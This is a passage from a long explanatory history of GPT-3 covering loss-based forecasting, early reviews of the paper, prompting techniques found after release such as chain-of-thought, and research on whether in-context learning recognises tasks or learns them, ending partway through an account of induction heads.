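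For the history of GPT-3, it matters more whether anyone could have extended the curves in advance than whether they were sharp. A smoother measure helps a forecaster only if they chose it beforehand and have scores from enough small models. Schaeffer and colleagues chose theirs after seeing the results. Their argument still weakens one piece of evidence for the surprise view, the impression that arithmetic appeared suddenly. The smaller GPT-3 models were probably improving at arithmetic with size before their exact-match scores rose much.

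### Forecasting scores since GPT-3

OpenAI did publish a forecast of this kind for its next major model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company predicted the model's results on a set of programming problems before training had finished, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The researchers extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate, which changes more smoothly than the pass rate itself, and left out the 15 hardest problems. The predictions were mostly accurate, though the report says some abilities remained hard to predict. This forecast, made three years after GPT-3, suggests that forecasting was difficult in 2020 partly because researchers lacked a method.

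Later attempts to predict task scores have had mixed results. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia and colleagues trained a series of small models with about 1 per cent of the compute used for the large models they wanted to forecast. They first predicted the large models' loss on the correct answers to a task, and then predicted accuracy from that loss. On four multiple-choice tasks, their predictions were within 2 points of the actual accuracy. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined existing data on many tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). They found that scores followed a predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely. GPT-3's LAMBADA results are an early example of such a change, since a new prompt format helped large models and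 hurt the smallest.

All of these methods assume that at least the loss is predictable. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports measurements of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposes perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log loss, so a log loss of 3.3 is a perplexity of about 27. Log loss is also called "log-perplexity".

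The evaluation group METR then plotted the figures by release date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Anyone who had extended the earlier line would have badly underestimated the models of late 2026.

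The bend is consistent with the scaling laws of 2020, which relate loss to size, data and compute, whereas METR's chart relates it to the calendar. A company can move down the same curve faster by spending more, or move to a better curve by improving its methods. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, which would produce such a bend. The measurements are also open to doubt. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during the period and that the sample of code is small, though he doubts that the bend is an artefact.

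The same figures show how loosely loss and ability are now connected. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which also had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among open-weight models trained to reason at length, the capability score at a given loss rose 52 per cent as fast as the score of the best such models, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent.

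GPT-3 had no such second stage, so its loss should have been a better guide to its scores than loss is today. Jared Kaplan, who made one of the first predictions that a very large model would keep improving and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, still regards loss as a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) are to using it as the basis for a limit on AI development. But forecasting a model's overall strength is very different from forecasting its particular scores. The fall in loss between 13 and 175 billion parameters was well predicted, but over the same range GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from under 10 per cent to 80, its Winogrande score rose 8 points and its WiC score stayed at chance.

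## What people outside OpenAI found after release

When OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, outsiders could not yet use the model. The first reviewers had only the paper's scores, charts and samples, and they disagreed about whether these contained anything new. People who could later write their own prompts found abilities that the paper hadn't reported and made some progress on a test that GPT-3 had failed.

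### A disappointing paper or a surprising one

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who worked in machine learning and ran a Tumblr bot built on GPT-2, wrote an early review of GPT-3. *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (2020) called the model "just a bigger GPT-2". GPT-2 had shown in 2019 how much a larger transformer could do. By 2020 this was well known, and several groups were already making bigger ones.

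In the same review, nostalgebraist also criticized the evidence for few-shot learning, arguing that if GPT-3 really learned as it read, more demonstrations should keep raising its scores. Brown and colleagues had plotted dozens of scores against model size but only a couple against the number of demonstrations. On SuperGLUE, nostalgebraist saw a gain from the first demonstration and then "a pretty flat line". The arithmetic prompts seemed even odder to nostalgebraist, because they contained 50 solved problems and it was hard to see what the fiftieth could add to the first 49. Brown and colleagues' results support this complaint, since GPT-3 was already almost perfect at two-digit addition after a single example.

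A small experiment with invented words did impress the reviewer. Given a definition of "farduddle" (to jump up and down really fast), GPT-3 wrote a plausible sentence about a little sister doing "crazy farduddles". Linguists use similar tests with children, and earlier language models had struggled with them. Brown and colleagues reported six successes in six attempts, but did not try a larger sample or compare models of different sizes.

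In the comments under the review, nostalgebraist judged from the paper's charts that few-shot scores on WiC and most of the reading tests had levelled off well below those of fine-tuned models. The BoolQ scores were too noisy to interpret, while Winogrande and many of the translation tests looked more promising. For practical use, the reviewer concluded, "I expect fine-tuning will always be preferred", because spending a few days preparing labelled data usually gave better results than anything possible without it.

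Other readers drew different conclusions from the same charts. A commenter called dxu pointed to the late jumps on arithmetic, BoolQ and the third round of ANLI, and suggested that scores on other tasks might also jump in a larger model. Daniel Kokotajlo thought OpenAI had predicted in the GPT-2 paper that the same design would grow more capable with size, and had now confirmed it. He had heard the argument for scaling before, but "deep down" he had expected some hidden limit to stop progress, so he was surprised by a result he thought OpenAI had predicted.

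Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, thought the learning from examples was the main result. Gwern writes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the benefits of scale continued "as forecasted by OpenAI" but calls the meta-learning "unpredicted". Gwern had expected the gains from scale to fade by about 100 billion parameters. In an imaginary dialogue, Gwern answers "Not that I know of" when asked whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that this would happen where it did.

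Gwern (2020) published the essay in the newsletter *May 2020 News* but revised it for years afterwards, so not all of it records first impressions. The essay also contains evidence against calling in-context learning "unpredicted". It quotes the DeepMind researcher Matthew Botvinick, whose group had been surprised to see meta-learning emerge in its own networks. Botvinick came to think meta-learning was unavoidable in any system that has a memory and is trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks. GPT-3 was trained differently, but someone who knew of that work had a reason to look for the effect in a language model.

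### Which claims held up

The complaint about uneven gains was correct, as the contrast between WebQuestions and ARC shows, and no theory available in 2020 explained the difference.

The prediction about fine-tuning was less accurate. In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist admitted assuming that "obviously" nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice. The review says nostalgebraist was "blindsided" by OpenAI's decision to sell access to GPT-3 through an API, a service that lets other people's programs send prompts to the model. Most people who use language models now write prompts and never assemble a dataset. The companies that make the models still fine-tune them to respond well to ordinary requests. Fine-tuning also kept its advantage on standard benchmarks. Nostalgebraist estimated that a model of GPT-3's type needed about 100 times as many parameters to match fine-tuned models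 of other designs.

Gwern was right that scaling would continue to bring gains and that standard benchmarks were a poor guide to what GPT-3 could do. Gwern also complained that "bad prompts" had lowered the published scores, and later experiments supported this. Two other claims in the essay look weaker. Gwern suggested that GPT-2 was too small for meta-learning, but it could translate a little when given sentence pairs. Gwern also thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race between companies. By February 2023, The Washington Post was describing such a race in *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails* (De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku, 2023).

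### Web pages from descriptions

OpenAI opened its API to a limited number of people in June 2020, and they soon posted many examples of its output on Twitter. The best known came from the developer Sharif Shameem, who built a tool that turned a plain description of a web page into code. According to Shameem, two samples in the prompt were enough to show GPT-3 what to do.

On 20 July, the Independent called GPT-3 a "mind-blowing" tool that could design websites and prescribe medicine in the headline of a story. Mind Matters (2020), a news site often sceptical of claims about AI, highlighted a more cautious part of the story, in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the hype "way too much" and said that the model "sometimes makes very silly mistakes" and that "We have a lot still to figure out."

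Amodei later used the web pages as an example of something OpenAI had not known. De Vynck and colleagues reported his remarks at a conference in February 2023. He said that the company found abilities it hadn't anticipated during GPT-3's training, such as speaking Italian and writing Python, but learned only after the release, from a user's tweet, that the model could also build JavaScript websites. In his view, to learn everything a model can do, a company has to "deploy it to a million people". He worried that a company could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

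The remark is good evidence that OpenAI had not tried this use, but weaker evidence that the use was hard to foresee. OpenAI already knew that GPT-3 could write Python, and JavaScript is the main language of web pages, so JavaScript would have been a natural thing to try next. If Shameem's account is right, the tool also depended on few-shot learning, the technique in the paper's title. Its users discovered that a prompt with two samples could replace some of a programmer's work, which nobody could have learned from a TriviaQA score.

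GPT-3 had done no better than chance on WiC, a test of word meaning, but a commenter on nostalgebraist's post reported that a user, Matt Brockman, had closed half the gap to the fine-tuned models only by rewriting the prompt. The comment doesn't include scores or the number of prompts Brockman tried. The number matters because anyone who tries enough prompts on a small test will find one that does well by luck. If the result is sound, OpenAI had reported a problem with its prompts as a weakness of the model.

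### Instructions that beat examples

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, used GPT-3 as a case study and found that well-worded zero-shot prompts "can significantly outperform few-shot prompts". They disputed the impression left by the GPT-3 paper that demonstrations were the best way to get results from the model, and that a zero-shot score showed how it did without help.

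One of their tests was translation from French. One of their prompts gave a French phrase followed by a statement that a masterful translator was about to translate it flawlessly, rather than just a request for the English version. This makes sense for a model trained to continue text. The web contains many bad translations, and one of those could follow a plain request, but a good translation is the more likely continuation of a sentence about a masterful translator.

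Demonstrations can also suggest patterns that the user didn't intend, which the model can't reliably distinguish from the intended ones. A player of AI Dungeon, an online text adventure that ran on GPT-3, complained in the comments on *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly* that after one request for a French or Romanian translation, the model would "randomly translate later prompts as well".

The GPT-3 paper's comparisons may therefore overstate how much the model gained from examples. In French-to-English translation, GPT-3 scored 18 BLEU points higher with 64 sentence pairs than with none. If a better instruction could have raised the zero-shot score, part of that difference was due to a poor prompt rather than anything the model gained from the pairs. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that in such cases the examples are better described as "locating an already learned task". They did not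 find that examples are generally useless, and a task that is hard to put into words may still need them.

Reynolds and McDonell also introduced the "metaprompt", a general prompt that gets the model to write its own, more specific prompt for a task. This saves the user from having to find the right instruction for every problem. OpenAI's paper had treated prompts mainly as a fixed part of each test, whereas Reynolds and McDonell treated writing them as a kind of programming in ordinary language.

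### Working in steps

The best-known late discovery is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so if it has to answer immediately, it must do all the computation for the problem before the first token of the answer. If it first writes "2 cans of 3 balls make 6 balls", the 6 becomes part of the text, and the model can use it to predict what comes next.

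Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* in January 2022. They used few-shot prompts like OpenAI's, typically with eight demonstrations, but included the reasoning in each demonstration as well as the answer. A few months later, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues dropped the demonstrations and added "Let's think step by step" after the question. Both groups tested models on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and Kojima's group also used an easier set, MultiArith.

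| Study | Model | Test | Without steps (%) | With steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, with demonstrations | PaLM, 540 billion parameters | GSM8K | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Wei and colleagues, with demonstrations | text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Kojima and colleagues, no demonstrations | text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| Kojima and colleagues, no demonstrations | text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 |

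Kojima and colleagues tested whether adding any phrase to the prompt would improve accuracy. On MultiArith, "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5 per cent, slightly worse than adding nothing, while "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" gave 72.2 per cent. The second phrase came from Reynolds and McDonell, who had used it a year earlier without measuring its effect across a range of problems.

Players of AI Dungeon had done this even earlier. *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, a post on the forum LessWrong from the summer of 2020, describes how one of them got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. The player first asked the model how to do it, and it proposed a procedure, with some correction. The player then ran two copies of the game, using one to pick out the next number in the list and the other to add that number to a running total. GPT-3 managed simple sums but struggled with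 larger ones, and the player had to ask again twice when it failed to answer.

The player wrote that they almost gave up several times before finding prompts that worked. One reader who tried the opening prompt got only a muddled reply, and another warned that people would be drawn to examples where it isn't obvious that "the human is doing a lot of work". That objection is fair here, since the player, not GPT-3, passed the numbers from one copy to the other. Still, the post shows that somebody was breaking problems into steps for GPT-3 within months of its release. The Atlantic told these players' story in April 2026, in an article by Reisner. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists it under the title "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning".

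### The original GPT-3 and its successors

In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak notes that the technique appeared 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, so people had discovered "a year and a half later" that a publicly released model was much more capable than they had thought. Matuschak draws the worrying conclusion that it may be impossible to evaluate a model's capabilities reliably before its release.

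The scores in the table come from models other than the original GPT-3, though the conclusion may still be right. PaLM was a Google model three times the size of GPT-3. OpenAI developed text-davinci-002 from a model trained on large amounts of code, then trained it further to follow instructions. Many people called it GPT-3, and it was available through the same API, but its weights differed from those of the May 2020 model. Kojima and colleagues also tried their phrase on the original 175-billion-parameter model. The phrase improved that model's scores too, but they remained far below those of text-davinci-002.

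So the rise from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent doesn't measure what OpenAI overlooked in 2020, because some of it depended on later training. The web pages, Brockman's WiC prompts, the translation prompts and the sums in AI Dungeon are less spectacular but better evidence about the original model. Anyone at OpenAI could have tried them if they had thought to.

### New abilities or new uses?

Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* treats Amodei's web pages and chain-of-thought prompting as examples of the same phenomenon. On this reading, OpenAI published GPT-3 without knowing about some of its abilities. Another reading is that OpenAI had announced a single very general ability, adapting to whatever is in the prompt, and other people then found uses for it.

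The second reading fits the web pages best. It also fits Wei and colleagues' method, which is few-shot prompting with longer answers in the demonstrations. Even Kojima's phrase counts as in-context learning under Brown and colleagues' definition, which includes prompts that contain only an instruction.

But this reading is trivially true if in-context learning means everything a model does in response to a prompt. Nobody could have worked out from the GPT-3 paper that asking for steps would multiply a score on word problems. In the paper's arithmetic tests, OpenAI gave the model solved problems with no working, counted how many of its answers were exactly right, and treated the result as a measure of how well GPT-3 could calculate. Someone who knew that GPT-3 adapted to its prompt still had to discover which prompts brought out which skills, and OpenAI had tried only a narrow range of prompts.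 In May 2020 the company knew that the ability existed and grew with model size, but not how much it could do. The benchmark scores were closer to a lower limit on the ability than a measurement of it.

Researchers are still finding that older models can do more than their first scores suggested. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), Leviathan, Kalman and Matias gave models the same prompt twice. Their models included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, both released in 2024. Without asking the models to reason, they found a significant improvement in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and a significant decline in none. A model that reads from left to right processes the beginning of a question before it has seen the end, but by the second copy it has seen the whole question. Brown and colleagues suspected in 2020 that GPT-3 was so poor at comparing two sentences because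 it read in only one direction. Repeating the prompt would have been an easy way to test this.

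## Whether the model learns a task or recognises one

Someone who got GPT-3 to build a web page from two samples could not tell whether the model had learned something new from them or had only used them to identify which of its existing skills to apply. Researchers call the first possibility task learning and the second task recognition.

This distinction affects how much OpenAI had predicted. If a prompt only identifies a task that the model learned from ordinary text, the hypothesis in the GPT-2 paper also covers few-shot learning, because 64 sentence pairs then identify the task just as the instruction "translate to french" does. If GPT-3 could learn a task that was missing from its training text, the hypothesis did not explicitly cover that ability.

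Brown and colleagues wrote in the GPT-3 paper that they could not tell whether the model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one from training. They described a range of possibilities. At one end, the training text contains demonstrations just like those in the prompt. Further along, the model knows the task in another format, or has to adapt a general skill, such as question answering, to a particular style. At the far end, it learns a skill "entirely de novo". They thought that GPT-3's position in this range could vary from task to task. Its ability to translate had to come from training, in their view, but it might learn from scratch to use invented words or to solve a set of word puzzles they had designed for the purpose.

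### Unscrambling words

The puzzles used the 10,000 most common English words of 5 to 14 letters. Brown and colleagues distorted each word in one of five ways and asked GPT-3 for the original. The table gives the percentage it got right:

| Distortion | Example | No demonstrations | One | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters inserted | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
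| Scrambled, except the first two and last two letters | opoepnnt → opponent | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Letters rotated | lyinevitab → inevitably | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Scrambled, except the first and last letters | criroptuon → corruption | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Reversed | stcejbo → objects | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Brown and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 "really does appear to learn" some artificial puzzles "at test time". It could rarely solve them without demonstrations, and the researchers thought puzzles this artificial were unlikely to appear in its training text, though they could not confirm this.

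The scores fit recognition about as well as they fit learning. A low zero-shot score may only mean that the instruction was poor, as seems to have happened with translation. On the task with inserted characters, 37 of the 59 points that GPT-3 gained came from the first demonstration. One example may be enough to identify a skill, though it is very little to learn one from. Web pages also contain many words with spaces or punctuation between the letters, since people write that way for emphasis or to get past word filters.

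GPT-3's results on reversed words count against a strong version of the learning view. A person would probably see the rule after two or three examples, yet GPT-3 got fewer than 1 in 200 right after a hundred. The difficulty may have been with spelling, though. GPT-3 reads text as tokens, which average about 0.7 of a word, so it has to break them into letters to solve any of these puzzles. Inserted punctuation probably makes this easier by splitting the word into single letters in the right order, whereas a reversed word arrives as a few meaningless fragments.

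### Prompts as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) gave the recognition view a mathematical form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They suppose that each training document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual layout of a short biography. A model learns to infer the concept because this helps it predict the rest of the document. After a prompt, it averages the predictions each learned concept would make, weighted by how probable that concept is given the prompt. Ortega and colleagues had illustrated essentially the same formula with coin flips in 2019, using tasks in place of concepts.

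Suppose a prompt consists of English sentences with their French translations. Before reading it, the model gives translation a probability of 1 per cent and some alternative 99 per cent. Suppose also that each pair is ten times as likely under translation as under the alternative. Each pair then multiplies the odds by ten:

odds of translation after n pairs = (1/99) × 10ⁿ

The probability that the task is translation is about 9 per cent after one pair, 50 per cent after two, 91 per cent after three and 99 per cent after four. By the fourth pair, the model produces French more reliably because translation has most of the weight in the average, not because the model has learned any more French.

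The same arithmetic explains why scores can level off early. The fourth pair adds 8 percentage points to the probability of translation and the fifth adds less than 1. If GPT-3 was recognising tasks, one would expect the nearly flat SuperGLUE scores that nostalgebraist had complained about.

Few-shot prompts, however, differ from ordinary documents. Xie and colleagues give the example of a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then continues "Marie Curie was". A biography would normally go from a nationality to an occupation, not to somebody else's name, so every join between two examples is misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that, given enough examples, the model still identifies the right concept if each example provides more information about it than the joins obscure. Longer examples help because they add information without adding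 joins.

The proof assumes that the right concept was in the training data, so it cannot show that GPT-3 never learns anything new. Xie and colleagues also invented a small artificial language with five concepts and trained small networks on it. The networks became more accurate as the prompts got longer, but they failed on prompts from concepts outside those five. The recognition view predicts this result, but a network that has seen only five concepts has had little chance to learn how to handle a sixth.

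### Random, flipped and invented labels

If demonstrations only identify a task, it should not matter much whether their answers are right. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on six models, from one with 774 million parameters to GPT-3. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but only six for GPT-3. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, and in one condition they replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Scores fell by 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice, and the models still generally did better than with no demonstrations.

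Other changes reduced performance more. Replacing the usual inputs with unrelated sentences typically lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the usual labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly from the text. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the overall format.

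Min and colleagues' result is strong evidence that recognition accounts for much of what few-shot prompts do on standard benchmarks, but weaker evidence that models cannot learn from demonstrations, because random labels contain no rule to learn. When a task has two possible labels, about half of the random ones are also correct by chance. When they made every label wrong, the classification performance of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J fell by nearly 10 per cent.

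Consistently wrong labels are a better test of learning. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) swapped labels such as "positive" and "negative" throughout the prompt but scored the answers against the true labels. A model that follows the demonstrations should score well below 50 per cent, while one that ignores them keeps its usual score. With 16 demonstrations of each class, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, which means it followed the swapped labels on more than three-quarters of the questions.

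Wei, Lu and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3 models, and this result matters more for the history of GPT-3. When every label in the demonstrations was wrong, even the largest model's accuracy fell only to about the level of guessing, so the demonstrations could cancel what the model had learned about the words but not reverse it.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports something similar for small models, whose answers matched the swapped labels 51.6 per cent of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6 per cent on another. It also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but the formula counts only answers that match both the true label and the swapped one. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero whatever the models answered.

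Later training can weaken or strengthen a model's ability to follow swapped labels. With such labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31 per cent, while that of Flan-PaLM, which was fine-tuned on instructions, did not fall below chance. Yet Flan-PaLM was better than PaLM at using "foo" and "bar" as labels, which have no usual meaning to overcome. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that fine-tuning on arbitrary symbols restored the ability to follow swapped labels, even though the training included none. Failure on swapped labels may therefore reflect a strong reliance on familiar meanings more than an inability to learn new pairings.

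In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) measured recognition and learning separately in models including the original GPT-3. On 16 datasets, they compared correct labels, random labels and abstract labels such as numbers. They reassigned the abstract labels for every test question and removed any instructions that might reveal the task. A model can do well with random labels only by recognising the task, whereas with abstract labels it has to learn from the prompt what each label means.

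With random labels, scores stayed roughly flat from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and more demonstrations hardly helped. With abstract labels, the small models gained little from extra demonstrations, but the largest GPT-3 model kept improving, and with 16 demonstrations it did about as well as with the correct labels. Min and colleagues had run most of their experiments on models of 13 billion parameters or fewer. At those sizes, Pan and colleagues also found little difference between correct and random labels.

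This is better evidence of learning in the original GPT-3 than the word puzzles, because the researchers knew that the pairing was new. But the model learns little from the prompt. Two labels can be assigned to two classes in only two ways, so the prompt has to supply only one bit of information. The ability to tell a good review from a bad one still comes from training. Pan and colleagues found a weaker trend on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also acknowledge that what they call learning might be "an advanced form" of recognition. GPT-2's hypothesis accounts for the model's ability to sort the reviews, but doesn't explicitly cover its ability to use new labels for the two classes.

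### Fitting a function inside the prompt

A list of numbers can follow a function that never occurred in training, which makes it a stricter test than a pair of labels. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer of GPT-2's design, with only 9.5 million parameters, on lists of this kind and nothing else. For each list, a program drew 20 random coefficients and produced examples of the function

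y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

The transformer saw the inputs and outputs of the earlier examples and had to predict the output of the next. Twenty examples are just enough to determine 20 coefficients exactly. On new functions, the trained model's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, compared with about 1 for always answering zero.

The model must have worked out each function from the prompt, because memorisation cannot explain its accuracy. It was trained on 32 million sets of coefficients, and the closest set to a new function would have given an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues trained a model on only 10,000 sets, the closest would have given an error of about 0.5, but the model did nearly as well as before.

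Dario Amodei's story about GPT-2 continuing a list of house prices describes a simpler problem of the same sort, but GPT-2 was trained on web pages, while Garg and colleagues' model was trained on millions of these exercises. Their experiment proves that a transformer can store a learning procedure in fixed weights, as recurrent networks had done in 2001, but not that training on web text would produce such a procedure.

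The experiment also makes the distinction between learning and recognition seem less clear. The model has not seen each function before, but it has been trained on other linear functions. In Xie and colleagues' terms, each of the infinitely many possible sets of coefficients is a concept. To recognise the right one, the model has to estimate 20 numbers from data, which most people would call learning.

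Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed that a transformer might do this by imitating gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights in training. Suppose a temporary model predicts y = Wx, with W starting at zero. After one step of size η on N examples, its prediction for a new input x is

prediction = (η/N) × [y₁(x₁·x) + y₂(x₂·x) + … + y_N(x_N·x)]

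The sum in brackets weights each earlier output by how well its input matches the new input. A simplified attention layer can compute exactly this. Suppose the prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and then gives 3. With η = 0.4, the formula gives 0.2 × [2 × 3 + 4 × 6] = 6, which continues the pattern. The temporary W has gone from 0 to 2, but it exists only in the network's activations.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained simplified layers on regression problems, and the layers either arrived at this solution or behaved very much like it. The researchers expected the solution to explain "a limited part of a complex process" in full transformers.

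*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) raised several objections after others had made bolder claims about real language models. The supporting experiments tested networks on the same exercises they had been trained on. The hand-built solution needs some weight matrices to be almost entirely zeros (over 99.99 per cent for a model with LLaMA-7B's dimensions), but LLaMA's actual matrices have far fewer. It also needs the factor η/N to change with the number of examples, with no explanation of how the model would determine that number.

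A further problem is that the sum above is the same whatever the order of the examples, but a language model's answers can change a good deal with the order of the demonstrations. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight demonstrations in ten different orders and found that prompting and fine-tuning differed in their sensitivity to order. This rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent on the whole set of examples. A rough resemblance remains possible, and they call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

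### Evidence from newer models

Even with abstract labels, a model can still read the text of a review and recognise what kind of task it has. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced some of the words in the text with unrelated ones. The replacements were consistent in one condition, so that "school" always became "apple", and random each time in the other. A model could work out the code only when the replacements were consistent, so the difference in accuracy between the two conditions measures learning from the prompt.

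With 20 demonstrations, four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters did better with the consistent code than with random replacements in 13 of 16 comparisons. The differences ranged from −0.5 to +9.5 points. On Amazon reviews, Llama 3.1 8B reached 82.6 per cent with 50 demonstrations of the consistent code and 72.5 per cent with random replacements. So the models learned something from the consistent code, but kept much of their accuracy without it. Fang and colleagues found no larger gap in a 70-billion-parameter model, which fits poorly with the idea that learning from the prompt keeps increasing with model size.

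*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) examines how three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters pick up arbitrary labels from a prompt. One prompt labels pleasant sentences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar". The models do this mainly with attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty heads copy the class of each sentence to the label after it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety others, which act much like induction heads, match the new sentence's class against the stored classes and copy the corresponding label.

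Gao and Gao tested this by changing single sentences. In one set of prompts with six demonstrations, replacing a sentence with one of the opposite class shifted the odds between the two labels by a factor of about 18. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class and length shifted them by about 8 per cent. A single answer therefore needed both a distinction the models had learned in training and a pairing they found in the prompt. The procedure also resembles von Oswald and colleagues' sum, since earlier outputs count more when their inputs match the new one, so a lookup can be hard to distinguish from a step of gradient descent. Gao and Gao found the same components in models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so learning new labels does not require a model of GPT-3's size.

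Demonstrations can also override a correct answer. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models of up to 8 billion parameters eight examples all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models preferred "dog" at most 12 per cent of the time, compared with 51 to 86 per cent after a balanced set of labels. In Llama-3.2-1B, Liu could read the correct answer from the middle layers almost every time, but the upper layers then replaced it.

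When the eight labels were nonsense words drawn from a list of five, four of the models gave 42 to 67 per cent of the probability to those five words and less than 0.2 per cent to "dog". Liu argues that this contradicts Xie and colleagues, because a Bayesian learner should find such varied nonsense uninformative. This argument is unconvincing, because a good Bayesian learner that had seen eight nonsense answers would expect a ninth. Liu's result does count against a simpler recognition view, in which the model uses the demonstrations to identify a familiar task and then gives that task's usual answers.

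The balance between task recognition and task learning may depend on how a model was trained. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning overall. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) argues that models acquire different strategies under different conditions, each a sensible adaptation to the data and the available computation. The original GPT-3 and a small model from 2026 may therefore respond to the same prompt in different ways.

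Even when models do learn from context, they may not generalise far. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (De Wynter, 2025) argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning. It also reports tests of four models on nine kinds of formal task, with up to 100 demonstrations and 1.89 million predictions per model. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of demonstrations, but the models' ability to generalise was limited. *CL-bench* (2026) set tasks that require new knowledge from long, realistic contexts. GPT-5.1, the best model tested, solved 23.7 per cent of the 1,899 tasks. The low score shows that this is much harder than learning two labels. But if the material was new, as intended, the roughly 450 successes are also evidence of learning well beyond anything in the GPT-3 paper.

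A Bayesian model cannot select a task that its training gave zero probability, however many demonstrations it sees. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) points out that it may not need to, because an unfamiliar task can consist of familiar parts. GPT-3 could have restored "succession" by skipping the punctuation and then completing a word from its letters, even if that puzzle had never appeared on a web page. The GPT-2 paper's hypothesis explains where the two skills would come from, but not how a few demonstrations could get a model to combine them.

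## What in ordinary text produces the ability

A few demonstrations can steer a model only if it learned during training to use earlier text to predict later text. OpenAI did not program a mechanism for this. Since 2022, researchers have looked for one inside trained transformers and altered training data to see which features of the data matter.

### Induction heads

The simplest mechanism they have found is the induction head. Suppose a model has read the tokens A B C A and has to predict the next one. B followed A last time, so B is a reasonable guess. A transformer can reach it with two attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones:

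1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token into the position after it. The position that holds B now also contains a record that A came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, A, with these records and finds a match at B's position.
3. The induction head copies B from that position to the output, which makes B more probable as the next token.

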